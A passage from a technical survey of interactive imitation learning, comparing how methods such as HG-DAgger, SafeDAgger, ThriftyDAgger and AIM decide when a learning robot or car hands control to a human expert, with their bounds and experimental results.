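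The learner starts with a countable set of candidate policies and a prior weight for each. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so candidates that predicted the action well gain weight. It then ranks the candidates by weight. A candidate counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the total weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses.

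The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible candidate assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, the learner hands control to the expert for that step.

Suppose two candidates are plausible at a fork. One turns left with probability 0.9 and right with 0.1, and the other turns left with 0.7 and right with 0.3. The learner goes left with probability 0.7, goes right with 0.1 and hands over to the expert with 0.2. It would never hand over if both candidates gave the same probabilities, and would always hand over if one were certain of left and the other of right.

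The bound on querying concerns the sum of the cubes of θ over the learner's whole unending life:

E[θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + …] ≤ A(24/w + 12) / α³.

Here A is the number of actions and w is the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, which must be among the candidates. Because the sum is finite, requests become rarer, though they may never stop. The true policy stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. A smaller α therefore makes the learner safer but steeply raises the bound on querying. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true policy stays plausible forever with probability at least 99%, but the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁵.

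As with OVI, the algorithm can do much better than its bound. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million candidate policies. Over 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, the learner made an average of 487 requests, and no client left. About three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so the human handled roughly 4% of the recommendations.

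The second guarantee is that, as long as the demonstrator's true policy is in the learner's set of plausible policies, the learner itself is never more likely to take an action than the demonstrator is. This holds because the learner uses the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives the action. The learner therefore never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. The theorem extends this from single actions to sequences of events, provided that neither the world nor the demonstrator reacts to who is in control. If an event's probability under the demonstrator shrinks to zero, so does the bound on its probability under the learner.

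The bound shrinks very slowly, however. With the numbers above and only 100 steps, it falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about e⁻³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem is therefore informative about events the demonstrator would essentially never cause, but is of little use for a one-in-a-million accident.

The method also demands a lot of computation, because the learner has to keep weights for every candidate. Cohen and colleagues note that the policy is computable if the candidates are all programs that run in linear time, but that set is infinite. The travel example was manageable because its half a million candidates break down into twelve independent features with three settings each. The designer also has to choose α well below w without knowing w, which Cohen and colleagues give no general method for estimating.

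### Asking before a catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the Bayesian weights with a measure of similarity between situations. In its model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. Small risks compound, so a learner that is safe with probability 0.999 at each step avoids catastrophe over 1,000 steps only 37% of the time.

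If a learner asks a mentor for help on a share of steps that tends to zero, then in the worst case the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof of this impossibility result divides the possible situations into more regions than the learner can ask about and chooses the safe action in each region independently. Help in one region therefore reveals nothing about the safe action in another, so the learner has to guess in the regions it hasn't asked about.

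A positive result needs assumptions that rule this out. The mentor's policy must come from a known class that is simple enough to learn when there are no catastrophes. The mentor's actions must also carry over between similar situations. For some fixed L, taking the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x may lower the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

The algorithm follows a standard online learning method but asks the mentor for help at random on a small share of steps, to keep learning which policies agree with the mentor. It also asks before taking any action that it has not seen the mentor take in a similar enough situation. Both the total added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps with a request tend to zero as the number of steps T grows.

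The number of requests to the expert grows roughly as T to the power (4k + 1)/(4k + 2), where T is the number of steps and k is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100,000 requests for k = 1 but about 720,000 for k = 10. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the method would need a much more compact description.

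This algorithm also requires a lot of computation, because it updates a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class. With one dimension, a million steps and a class with a VC dimension (the standard measure of complexity) of 5, the approximation may contain up to about 10²⁸ policies.

A learner can avoid catastrophe without completing its task, as a parked car does. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to total reward when the learner's actions have permanent effects. Many earlier guarantees compared the learner with a reference policy on the states the learner had reached, so a car already in a ditch counted as successful if nothing could get it out. This paper instead compares the learner with the mentor's own run from the same starting point. The average shortfall per step and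 the rate of requests for help still tend to zero, but as before, the learner needs many more steps when situations have many dimensions.

### Where a reward enters

None of the learners in these theorems observes a reward. In the bounds on cloning, STAGGER and OVI, a reward or cost defines the loss, but the learner never sees it. The guarantees of Cohen and colleagues involve no reward, since they compare only the probabilities of actions and events. In the 2024 model of Plaut and colleagues, the learner never observes the payoffs, so the guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption. The same is true of the rewards in the 2025 extension, where the learner sees only states, its own actions and the mentor's answers.

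An expert who also supplies Q-values can be even more useful. Foster and colleagues construct two-step tasks in which a learner matches the expert after a few runs if it receives the expert's Q-values in the states it visits, but may need arbitrarily many runs if it receives only actions. Adding the same values to a fixed set of demonstrations does not help. AggreVaTe uses the expert's Q-values in this way, which is why it needs a task cost.

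The theorems also assume that an expert is already available. For their walking experiments, Foster and colleagues first had to train one by reinforcement learning on the task's reward.

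## Letting the human decide when to take over

Under DAgger, people label actions for a car that does not respond to them, which makes their labels worse. In HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger), the learner drives until the human decides to take over, and the human then has sole control until the correction is finished.

### One round of HG-DAgger

Kelly and colleagues start from a cloned policy, because an untrained one would take the car to places that a trained one never visits. Each round then has five steps:

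1. The learner drives while the human watches.
2. When the human judges that the car has entered an unsafe state, the human takes the controls.
3. The human steers back to a safe state, with no interference from the learner, and hands control back.
4. The system records what the learner observes and what the human does at every step of the recovery. It records no training data while the learner drives.
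5. After several runs, the new pairs join all the earlier ones, including the original demonstrations, and the learner retrains on the whole set.

Let P be the set of states the human considers safe, x the full state, and o the part of it that the learner observes. The gate g(x) is 0 if x is in P and 1 otherwise. In round i, the car follows

πᵢ(x) = g(x) π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) π̂ᵢ(o),

where π_H is the human's policy and π̂ᵢ the learner's. This has the same form as DAgger's mixture, with the human's judgement in place of the weighted coin. Nobody ever writes P down. The system can only observe when the human takes the wheel and when the human lets go.

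From the ten-step drive, HG-DAgger would store three pairs, for steps 7, 8 and 9. It would discard the good driving in steps 1 to 3, the drift in steps 4 to 6, and step 10. DAgger would label all ten steps, but with HG-DAgger the car actually returns to its lane, and the human feels the effect of every turn of the wheel.

The formula counts steps 4 to 6 as safe because the human didn't take over. But the human may have been slow to react, and *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports that such delays occurred naturally when an expert supervised.

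### Measuring the learner's doubt

The learner in HG-DAgger is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all learn the same task. Their outputs tend to differ more in states where they have little data. Here each network outputs a steering angle and a speed. Kelly and colleagues calculate the variance of each output across the networks and define the learner's *doubt* as the square root of the sum of the two squared variances. For example, variances of 0.3 and 0.4 give a doubt of 0.5.

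At each takeover, the system logs the doubt at that moment. After training, it averages the last quarter of the log to get a threshold, τ. With 40 takeovers, τ would be the average of the last ten values. Earlier values are less informative about the finished policy because they come from policies with less training. States with a doubt of at most τ make up the estimated safe set.

Kelly and colleagues use the threshold to assess the finished policy, not to call the human. They suggest that a future system could use it to hand control to a more cautious controller. Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) point out in *Fighting Failures with FIRE* that Kelly and colleagues did not build an alert for the expert. An alarm set at τ would miss some of the situations in which the human stepped in, because τ is an average and some of the logged doubts lie below it.

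To test the threshold, Kelly and colleagues started a trained policy in simulation from states inside and outside the estimated safe set. The policy collided about once every 1,650 metres when started inside the set and about once every 130 metres when started outside it, which is 12 times as often. It also left the road 20 times as often when started outside. Some of this gap may come from easy cases, because the starting positions spanned 12 metres across a road 6 metres wide, so some of them were off the road.

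### The driving experiments

The task was to weave between stationary cars, spaced about 30 metres apart, on a two-lane road. Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 of the expert's actions, and then trained for five more rounds with about 2,000 new labels per round. The last HG-DAgger round added fewer labels because the learner rarely needed help by then. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster than the other two methods and, unlike DAgger, did not become unstable in the later rounds.

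The road test used a real car and simulated obstacles. A safety driver monitored the car while the expert, who could see the simulated obstacles, used a second steering wheel and set of pedals. Turning this wheel took control from the learner, and pressing a button gave it back.

Over roughly a kilometre of test driving per method, HG-DAgger had no collisions or road departures. DAgger had one of each, and cloning had one collision and six departures. The distribution of HG-DAgger's steering angles was also 21% closer to the human's than DAgger's was.

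Kelly and colleagues say that the road data are too limited for statistical significance. A policy that collides once per kilometre on average would complete a given kilometre without a collision about 37% of the time, so the difference between DAgger and HG-DAgger could easily be luck. The difference between cloning's six departures and HG-DAgger's zero is harder to attribute to luck, but it is only evidence that HG-DAgger does better than cloning.

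A similar method, developed at about the same time, provides better evidence that takeovers add something to demonstrations. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018), four people taught a simulated drone to land on a small platform. Each person trained one policy with 20 demonstrations, another with 20 episodes of takeovers, and a third with ten of each.

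The mixed policies landed successfully 90% of the time, against 76% for demonstrations alone, and needed 38% fewer recorded actions. Policies trained on takeovers alone did worst. They started from random behaviour, so their result supports starting HG-DAgger with cloning.

### What the human has to supply

HG-DAgger needs no reward because the learner trains only to match the human's actions, which the human chooses based on their own sense of what is safe. The human also never has to label the learner's driving.

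The human has to watch the whole time. Kelly and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable wherever a person cannot quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react to it. Their comparison counts labels, which leaves out much of this work. Collecting 2,000 labels takes 2,000 steps of driving under DAgger, but 10,000 under HG-DAgger if the human is in control a fifth of the time, and someone has to watch every step. Ablett and colleagues add that nobody can say in advance how many corrections a policy will need, so the job may be exhausting.

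The human must also be good at recovering, because the learner copies the recoveries. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in eight people who supervised simulated robot arms on three tasks. It scored every action with a Q-function trained separately on the task's reward. By this measure, people's corrections were worse than their ordinary demonstrations.

The same study casts doubt on the form of the gate g(x), which assumes that people judge only the current state. The moments of takeover hardly stood out by their scores, as they should have if that were true. Instead, people tended to step in after the robot had stopped making progress or started losing it. A realistic model of the human would therefore need the last several states as its input. This may matter less for a car heading toward an obstacle than for a slow robot arm that keeps missing its target.

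### Why DAgger's guarantee does not carry over

Ablett and colleagues note that training on takeovers alone is, strictly speaking, no longer DAgger. Ross and colleagues' theorem bounds how badly the learner can perform, based on how often it disagrees with the expert across all the states it visits. HG-DAgger measures disagreement only where the human was driving, so the training error can be zero while the learner drives badly everywhere else.

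Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) show in *Expert Intervention Learning* that only part of the guarantee remains. At least one policy produced during training will imitate the human's recoveries nearly as well as is achievable, but it may still do arbitrarily badly at avoiding the need for recovery.

Their counterexample has two forks. At the first, going right is fine, while going left leads to the second fork, which the expert considers bad enough to take over. There the expert goes left. HG-DAgger stores only this second choice, so a learner that goes left at both forks matches every stored label. Training need not change it, and the expert has to take over on every run.

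Initial demonstrations would solve this small example because they would show the expert going right at the first fork. They help less on a real road, where a drift can begin in a state that neither the demonstrations nor the takeovers cover. A learner that drifts at step 4 of every drive and steers back correctly from step 7 would match all three labels from the ten-step drive.

Spencer and colleagues saw something similar on a one-tenth-scale car. Their HG-DAgger policy learned to avoid collisions but weaved, and its steering was almost twice as jerky as the human's. They attribute this to a data set made up largely of abrupt recoveries. Some later methods therefore also train on the learner's own driving, weighting some stretches more heavily than others, as *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) recounts.

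Distribution shift also returns on a small scale within each takeover. The learner's driving led to the state at step 7, but the human's driving led to the states at steps 8 and 9. If the learner later makes the first correction slightly wrong, it reaches a state at step 8 that has no label until another takeover provides one.

### Blending the two actions

A takeover also makes control jump abruptly from one driver to another. With *BlenDAgger*, from September 2026, the human still decides when to intervene, but the policy keeps a share of the control:

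executed action = (1 − α) × human's action + α × policy's action.

HG-DAgger is the special case in which α is 0 during every intervention. BlenDAgger recalculates α at each step, separately for a robot arm's horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation. It uses three quantities. The similarity S is 1 if the human and the policy push in the same direction and −1 if they push in opposite directions. The confidence C runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the robot's observations look unlike its training data. The magnitude M, also from 0 to 1, measures how hard the human is pushing. The target for α is f(S) × f(C), where

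f(w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(w − M − 0.5))),

and the system smooths α over time so that the human can adjust to it.

Suppose the human and the policy agree on the direction and the policy is fully confident, so that S and C are both 1. The policy then keeps 78% of the control under a gentle push (M = 0.3) and almost none under a firm one (M = 0.8). If the human pushes at right angles to the policy's movement, even the gentle push gives the human nearly full control.

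The policy then trains on the blended action, so the label depends partly on what the policy was already doing. This takes the method further from the setting of DAgger's theorem.

In the main comparison, the two developers supplied corrections over five rounds per task. The resulting policies reached these success rates on their own:

| Task | HG-DAgger | BlenDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Scooping almonds into a bag (real robot) | 15% | 50% |
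| Putting a can in a cupboard (real robot) | 40% | 70% |
| Preparing coffee (simulation) | 19% | 27% |
| Thawing food in a microwave (simulation) | 5% | 12% |
| Moving an object to a cabinet (simulation) | about 90% | about 90% |

Each result on a real robot comes from 20 trials, so the gap on the almond task is 10 successes against 3. On the coffee task, BlenDAgger led HG-DAgger by 27% to 5% after three rounds, but HG-DAgger closed much of the gap in later rounds.

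Blending made changes of control 57% smoother and kept the corrected movements 14% closer to those in the training data. Either effect could explain the higher scores. The exact formula for α seems to matter less, since several simpler versions also did better than HG-DAgger.

Fourteen novices also tried both methods on the real robots. With blending, they finished faster and spent fewer steps correcting, but they did not report that it lowered their workload or felt smoother. Policies trained on their data improved less than those trained on the developers' data. BlenDAgger did better than HG-DAgger in three of four comparisons, and on the almond task, training on the novices' HG-DAgger corrections reduced the policy's success rate to zero. Blending may therefore offer some protection against unskilled corrections.

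Blending does not always help the person at the controls. In *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), people assisted a pretrained robot policy without retraining it. On a real arm, the human and robot together completed the task 77% of the time with full takeovers, 64% with an equal blend, and 67% with a blend based on similarity. In simulation, the similarity-based blend did best at 75%, while the equal blend reached 44%, no better than a human controlling the robot alone. One of the simulated tasks required long movements directly against the policy, and an equal blend cancels much of such a movement. These results do not contradict BlenDAgger's, which concern what the policy learns afterwards rather than how well the human and robot perform together.

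### Pushing on a policy that keeps running

Abrupt takeovers are a particular problem when a robot is pressing on something, because the human has to match the robot's force at once or the arm jerks. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) avoids this switch of control by keeping the policy running while the human pushes on a handle attached to the end of the arm. The arm gives way like a stiff spring, by about one centimetre for a push of 10 newtons. The human can feel how the policy is moving the arm and control the size of the correction by how hard they push. A button on the handle marks when each correction starts and ends.

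The corrections train a second, much smaller network, and the original policy does not change. This *residual policy* adds small adjustments to the original policy's movements 50 times per second and sets how hard the robot should press. When the human isn't correcting, the system records a correction of zero. HG-DAgger would discard those stretches, but here they train the residual policy when not to adjust the original policy's movements.

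Xu and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, using 50 episodes of corrections per task and 20 trials per result. The success rate rose from 40% to 100% for standing up books that lay flat on a shelf, and from 20% to 70% for fitting a belt around two pulleys. The same kind of residual policy, trained on full takeovers, succeeded 45 and 30 percentage points less often on the two tasks and sometimes made large, erratic movements. Part of the overall gain came from sensing and controlling force, since versions without force did much worse.

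How the policy was trained on the corrections also mattered. Retraining the original policy on the demonstrations and corrections together barely changed its success rate, probably because the 150 original demonstrations outweighed the corrections. Fine-tuning it on the corrections alone made it worse.

The method worked best with a single round of training. When Xu and colleagues updated the residual policy after every ten episodes, training became unstable, the human had to make larger and larger corrections, and the final policy failed every time. They recommend using the method only after the original policy succeeds in at least 10% to 20% of attempts. To use the handle, the human must stand within reach of the robot, and so cannot supervise several robots from a distance.

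## Letting the learner decide when to ask

Robot-gated methods remove the need for constant watching, because the system itself decides when to call the expert.

While the learner is in control, the system has no expert actions for comparison, so it must estimate whether the expert would object. During a takeover, it can compare each expert action with the one the learner would have taken. Most robot-gated methods therefore use one rule to start a takeover and another to end it. Although few of these methods have guarantees like those in the theory of asking for help, they work with ordinary neural networks.

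### Predicting the gap to the expert

SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trains a second network to predict when the learner will depart from the expert. This network reads the driving network's internal features and classifies each state as "safe" or "unsafe". A state counts as unsafe if the learner's and expert's steering commands, which run from −1 to 1, differ by more than 0.05 (a squared difference of more than 0.0025). About 22% of the initial training examples were unsafe by this measure. The classifier needs the expert's actions during training but not while the car is driving.

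The learner drives while the classifier outputs "safe", and the expert drives otherwise. The expert labels only the unsafe states. The learner and the classifier are both retrained after each round. Compared with DAgger, this saves the expert from labelling every state and keeps a poorly trained learner from crashing so often.

Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a racing simulator. The expert was a program that read the positions and speeds of the other cars, while the learner saw only a camera image. SafeDAgger collected 70,000 labelled images over three rounds. DAgger trained on the same number, drawn at random from a much larger set. SafeDAgger improved much faster, and after the third round its policy drove perfectly on the test tracks without help. Both methods used the same number of labels, so the difference came from which states they collected.

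The classifier's missed dangers are harder to correct than its false alarms. If it flags a harmless state, the expert's label shows that the gap was small. If it passes a dangerous state, SafeDAgger collects no label there, so the new data can't expose the error. The classifier's own training set doesn't help much either, because it comes from the expert's driving and so contains few of the states that only the learner reaches.

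A program can also take over within a single step, a thirtieth of a second in this simulator, but a person needs more notice. Zhang and Cho therefore trained another classifier to predict the gap one second ahead, and report a similar trend.

### Fewer, longer takeovers

With a single cut-off, control can flip back and forth. The learner regains control as soon as the classifier's output drops just below the cut-off, and may lose it again a step later. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure what this costs the expert:

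burden = L × number of switches + number of expert actions,

where L is the time one switch takes, in units of one action. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches and cost 20L + 20. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost 4L + 20. If L = 5, the totals are 120 and 40, although the expert performs 20 actions either way.

LazyDAgger keeps SafeDAgger's classifier for starting a takeover, but ends the takeover only when the true gap between the expert's action and the learner's proposal falls below a stricter threshold. If the threshold for starting is 0.015 and the one for ending is a quarter of that, about 0.004, a gap of 0.01 is too small to start a takeover but large enough to prolong one. As in a thermostat, using two thresholds helps avoid rapid switching. LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the expert's actions so that each takeover covers a wider range of states.

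On three simulated walking robots, with a trained program as the expert, LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. However, longer takeovers can require more expert actions. On the robot with the 46% reduction, LazyDAgger lowers the total burden only if a switch takes more time than 7.6 actions.

Hoque and colleagues also had a real robot smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth while a person stood by to help. The policy did not learn during these trials, so the trials tested only the gates. With LazyDAgger's gate, the robot and the person together completed 8 of 10 trials, compared with 2 of 10 with SafeDAgger's. Control switched 21 times instead of 53, but the person performed 43 actions instead of 34. SafeDAgger often gave control back before the person had finished the hard part. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the gate did not request help even though the policy's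 actions were far from the person's, so a better rule for ending takeovers would not have prevented them.

### Disagreement among networks

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) argue in *EnsembleDAgger* that SafeDAgger's fixed limit on the gap is too strict where errors are harmless and too loose where they are dangerous. Ideally the limit would tighten as danger gets closer, but the system does not know where the danger is. They use familiarity as a stand-in for distance from danger, reasoning that experts tend to keep away from danger, so states close to it will be rare in the training data.

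An ensemble of networks measures familiarity by how much the networks disagree, as in HG-DAgger's doubt. The learner acts only if it passes two tests:

- the squared gap between the ensemble's average action and the expert's action is at most τ;
- the variance of the networks' actions is at most χ.

Otherwise the expert acts. The same two tests at the next step decide whether control returns to the learner.

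This gate makes training safer but doesn't reduce the expert's work, because the system needs the expert's action at every step, either to carry it out or to compare it with the learner's. *CubeDAgger* (2025) also describes the method this way, and Menda and colleagues say they were not trying to reduce queries during a run.

To compare the two tests on balancing a pendulum upright, they set the thresholds so that each test let the learner act in the same share of all states. The variance test let the learner act in states close to the training data, while the gap test let it act in scattered states, some of them dangerous, where it matched the expert by chance. On a simulated running robot, the variance test alone produced better learners than the gap test alone, for the same loss in the joint performance of learner and expert. Using both tests improved the joint performance further, but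 improved the learner only slightly and only at one setting.

Menda and colleagues acknowledge that the variance test on its own allows errors of any size in a sufficiently familiar state.

### A mistake that all the networks share

Suppose five networks steer the car in the ten-step drive, and the system asks for help when their variance exceeds 0.001. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, used these settings for their version of EnsembleDAgger in a driving simulator. At step 4 the road starts to bend left, and the expert would steer at −0.30. The view looks much like the straight roads that fill the demonstrations, so the networks output −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02. Their average is 0, and their variance is

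(0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0 + 0.0001 + 0.0004) / 5 = 0.0002.

This is a fifth of the threshold, so the system does not ask the expert, and the car drifts toward the shoulder. The squared difference between the system's action and the expert's is 0.09, which is 36 times SafeDAgger's limit.

Later the car reaches a straight road with unfamiliar markings. The networks output −0.10, −0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.10. Their average is again 0, which is now correct. But their variance is 0.005, so the system asks for help it does not need.

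No fixed threshold gets both cases right. The threshold would have to be below 0.0002 to catch the mistake at step 4, and the system would then also ask for help on the unfamiliar road and in many other harmless places. Variance measures whether the networks agree, and networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. The original EnsembleDAgger would have caught the error with its gap test, but only because the expert supplies an action at every step.

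Cai and colleagues show two similar cases from their simulator. When the car ahead suddenly turned right, the expert saw a need to intervene, but the variance stayed below the threshold. With a more capable learner, the variance triggered a request on a curve the learner could already handle.

### Adding the risk of failure

Familiar states can also be hard. A robot threading a ring over a peg passes through the same narrow position on every attempt, and a small error there ruins it. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore asks for help when a state is novel or risky. Novelty is the variance of five networks' actions, averaged over the components of the action. Risk is 1 − Q(s, a), where Q estimates the probability that the current policy will complete the task after taking action a in state s.

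The estimate trains on a signal that is 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. If s is a completed state, the target for Q(s, a) is 1. In any other state, the target is

γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

where s′ is the next state, π(s′) is the policy's action there, and γ = 0.9999 is a discount that slightly favours early success. A policy that is certain to finish in 100 steps has a Q of about 0.99, and so a risk of 0.01. If it fails half the time from the same state, the risk is about 0.5.

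The completion signal is the simplest form of ground-truth reward, and someone has to supply it, for example by programming a test for whether the ring is on the peg. The policy update needs no reward because it uses only the human's actions, but the gate does need one. In simulation, Hoque and colleagues also ran ten extra attempts by the policy alone after every 2,000 training steps to keep the risk estimate current.

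A suitable limit on the gap also depends on the scale of the actions. A limit of 0.0025 marked about a fifth of Zhang and Cho's driving examples as unsafe, while Hoque and colleagues used 0.008 to mark a similar share when they ran SafeDAgger on a robot arm. With ThriftyDAgger, the designer instead sets a budget, such as 1% of steps. At that budget, a takeover starts when novelty or risk is higher than in 99% of the states the learner has visited. It ends only when the human's action and the learner's proposal are closer than average and the risk is below its median. Moderately high risk would therefore prolong a takeover without being enough to start one.

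The budget limits how often takeovers start, but not how long they last. In a simulated peg task with a budget of 1%, novelty triggered a takeover on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, yet the human was in control for 42% of the 10,000 training steps. The table compares the methods after these steps. The human actions do not include the 2,687 demonstrated actions that every method started with.

| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Success without help |
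|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger without the risk test | 87 | 936 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger without the novelty test | 60 | 2,555 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger's policy learned from more than twice as many corrections as HG-DAgger's, which may explain part of its lead. Quantity can't be the only factor, because the version of ThriftyDAgger without the novelty test used far more human actions than the version without the risk test and did no better.

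A study with ten participants gives stronger evidence that the gate helps the person. Each participant supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game between requests for help. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks and the participants found 33 pairs of cards, compared with 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs with LazyDAgger, and 3.0 tasks and 18 pairs with SafeDAgger. With HG-DAgger, the participants skipped the game to watch all three robots, but the robots completed only 5.1 tasks. ThriftyDAgger also needed the fewest human actions, so extra human work does not explain its better results.

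On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, HG-DAgger's in 10, and behavior cloning's in none. The difference between the first two is too small to show which is better.

### Learning where the expert would object

Cai and colleagues' method, AIM (Adaptive Intervention Mechanism), estimates whether the expert would step in if the learner took a particular action. They call this estimate a proxy Q-function. Its scale is the reverse of an ordinary Q-function's, so a high value means an intervention is likely.

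In the first two runs, the expert decides when to take over, and this provides the initial data. AIM stores the expert's steps in one data set and the learner's in another. For each state s in the expert's set, let a_h be the expert's action and a_r the action the current learner would take. AIM fits Q to two targets:

- Q(s, a_h) = −1, because the expert has no reason to override their own action;
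- Q(s, a_r) = +1, but only if the squared distance between a_r and a_h exceeds a tolerance ε.

Written as a loss to minimise, averaged over the expert's states, this is

[Q(s, a_h) + 1]² + f × [Q(s, a_r) − 1]²,

where f is 1 if the distance exceeds the tolerance and 0 otherwise. AIM recalculates a_r as the policy changes. Once the learner has picked up the expert's action in some state, that state no longer produces a target of +1.

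These targets can reveal the mistake that all five networks share in the example. If the data include a correction at a similar bend, steering at −0.30 gets a target of −1 and driving straight gets +1, however closely the networks agree. Without such a correction, AIM has no direct evidence of the mistake.

The targets apply only to states where the expert drove. To extend the estimate to other states, AIM adds a temporal-difference loss, which links the value at one step to the value at the next:

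[Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)]².

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over all possible actions a′ in that state, and γ is 0.99. An ordinary Q-function would also add the reward for the step, but AIM has no reward. Training therefore moves the value at each step toward 0.99 times the highest value at the next step.

If the ten-step drive is one of the initial runs, the expert takes over at step 7, and the learner's proposal to carry on toward the shoulder gets a target of +1. If nothing else affects the values, the learner's actions at steps 6, 5 and 4 get 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. In a later run, the system could therefore ask for help when the drift starts rather than three steps later. But the values fall so slowly that the good driving at steps 3, 2 and 1 would still get 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94, so they do not show where the mistake began.

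AIM asks for help when the value of the learner's proposed action is above a threshold. To set the threshold, it calculates the value of the current policy's action in every state in the learner's data set and takes the 95th percentile. About 5% of these states always lie above a freshly calculated threshold, however good the learner is. AIM can ask less often than that only if the states the learner now encounters have lower values than the stored ones. Requests did become rarer on a simple test road. After 2,000 training steps, AIM asked for help only near some traffic cones and a roadblock, and after 4,000 steps it had stopped asking. ThriftyDAgger was still asking near the obstacles.

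The expert hands back control when the squared distance between the two actions is no larger than ε, which AIM sets to the average over the expert's data. The policy trains only to imitate the expert's actions, and its update does not use the proxy Q-function.

The main experiment used MetaDrive, a simulator in which the car has to get through heavy traffic on roads it has not trained on. A trained network served as the expert, and each method could use up to 2,000 "expert-involved steps". After training, AIM's policy reached its destination in 82% of test runs, close to the expert's 84%. EnsembleDAgger reached 60%, ThriftyDAgger 58% and behaviour cloning 33%.

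The version of EnsembleDAgger in this comparison starts takeovers using only the variance test, with a fixed threshold, so its score is weak evidence about the original method. Its figures are also inconsistent. If 60% of runs reached the destination, average route completion should be at least 60%, but the reported average is 54%.

In a second task, navigating through several rooms and doors, AIM succeeded 63% of the time, ThriftyDAgger 42% and EnsembleDAgger 38%. AIM needed about 400 expert actions, while the other two used up their 2,000.

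The temporal-difference loss appears to be essential. Without it, AIM's success rate in MetaDrive fell from 82% to 57%, about the same as ThriftyDAgger's.

### Who pays for the watching

For human-gated methods, Cai and colleagues count every training step toward the budget of 2,000 steps, because the expert has to watch throughout. For robot-gated methods, they count only the steps on which the expert acts. The table shows the effect in MetaDrive. PVP (Proxy Value Propagation) is a human-gated method that also learns from the moments of takeover.

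| Method | Steps charged | Expert actions | All training steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 2,000 | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | 1,900 | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

HG-DAgger, which pays for watching in the same way as PVP, reached 61%.

AIM and PVP appear to have used similar budgets, but the budget counts only expert actions for methods like AIM and all training steps for methods like PVP. AIM used 7,700 training steps and 1,900 expert actions, while PVP used 2,000 training steps and 400 expert actions. AIM therefore had almost five times as many expert actions to learn from and almost four times as much driving.

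Another experiment by Cai and colleagues compares the methods after equal amounts of driving, measuring how often the learner departs from the expert in situations that call for a sharp turn or sudden braking. After 5,000 training steps, AIM and PVP departed from the expert about equally often, with similar numbers of expert actions. The 20-point lead in the table is therefore poor evidence that AIM learns more from the same experience. It does show what AIM can achieve if the expert's time is scarce and the learner can drive unsupervised as much as it needs.

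In a simulator, the learner can drive without any human effort, because nobody has to watch and a crash does no harm. On a public road, someone would have to be ready to brake during all 7,700 steps, and AIM would lose its advantage in human effort. The measure of effort also leaves out the time a person needs for each switch of control. LazyDAgger's burden formula would include this time, but it requires the number of switches, which the published results table omits.

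The comparison with ThriftyDAgger does not have this problem, since both methods' budgets count expert actions. ThriftyDAgger had slightly more expert actions than AIM and more driving, and still did worse. EnsembleDAgger had less than half as much driving as AIM because its gate put the expert in control on 55% of steps, which used up its budget early.

### Gates that do not depend on the policy

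SafeDAgger's classifier, the ensembles and AIM's proxy Q-function are all specific to one policy and must be updated when it changes. Another approach is to judge the robot's situation, regardless of which policy led to it.

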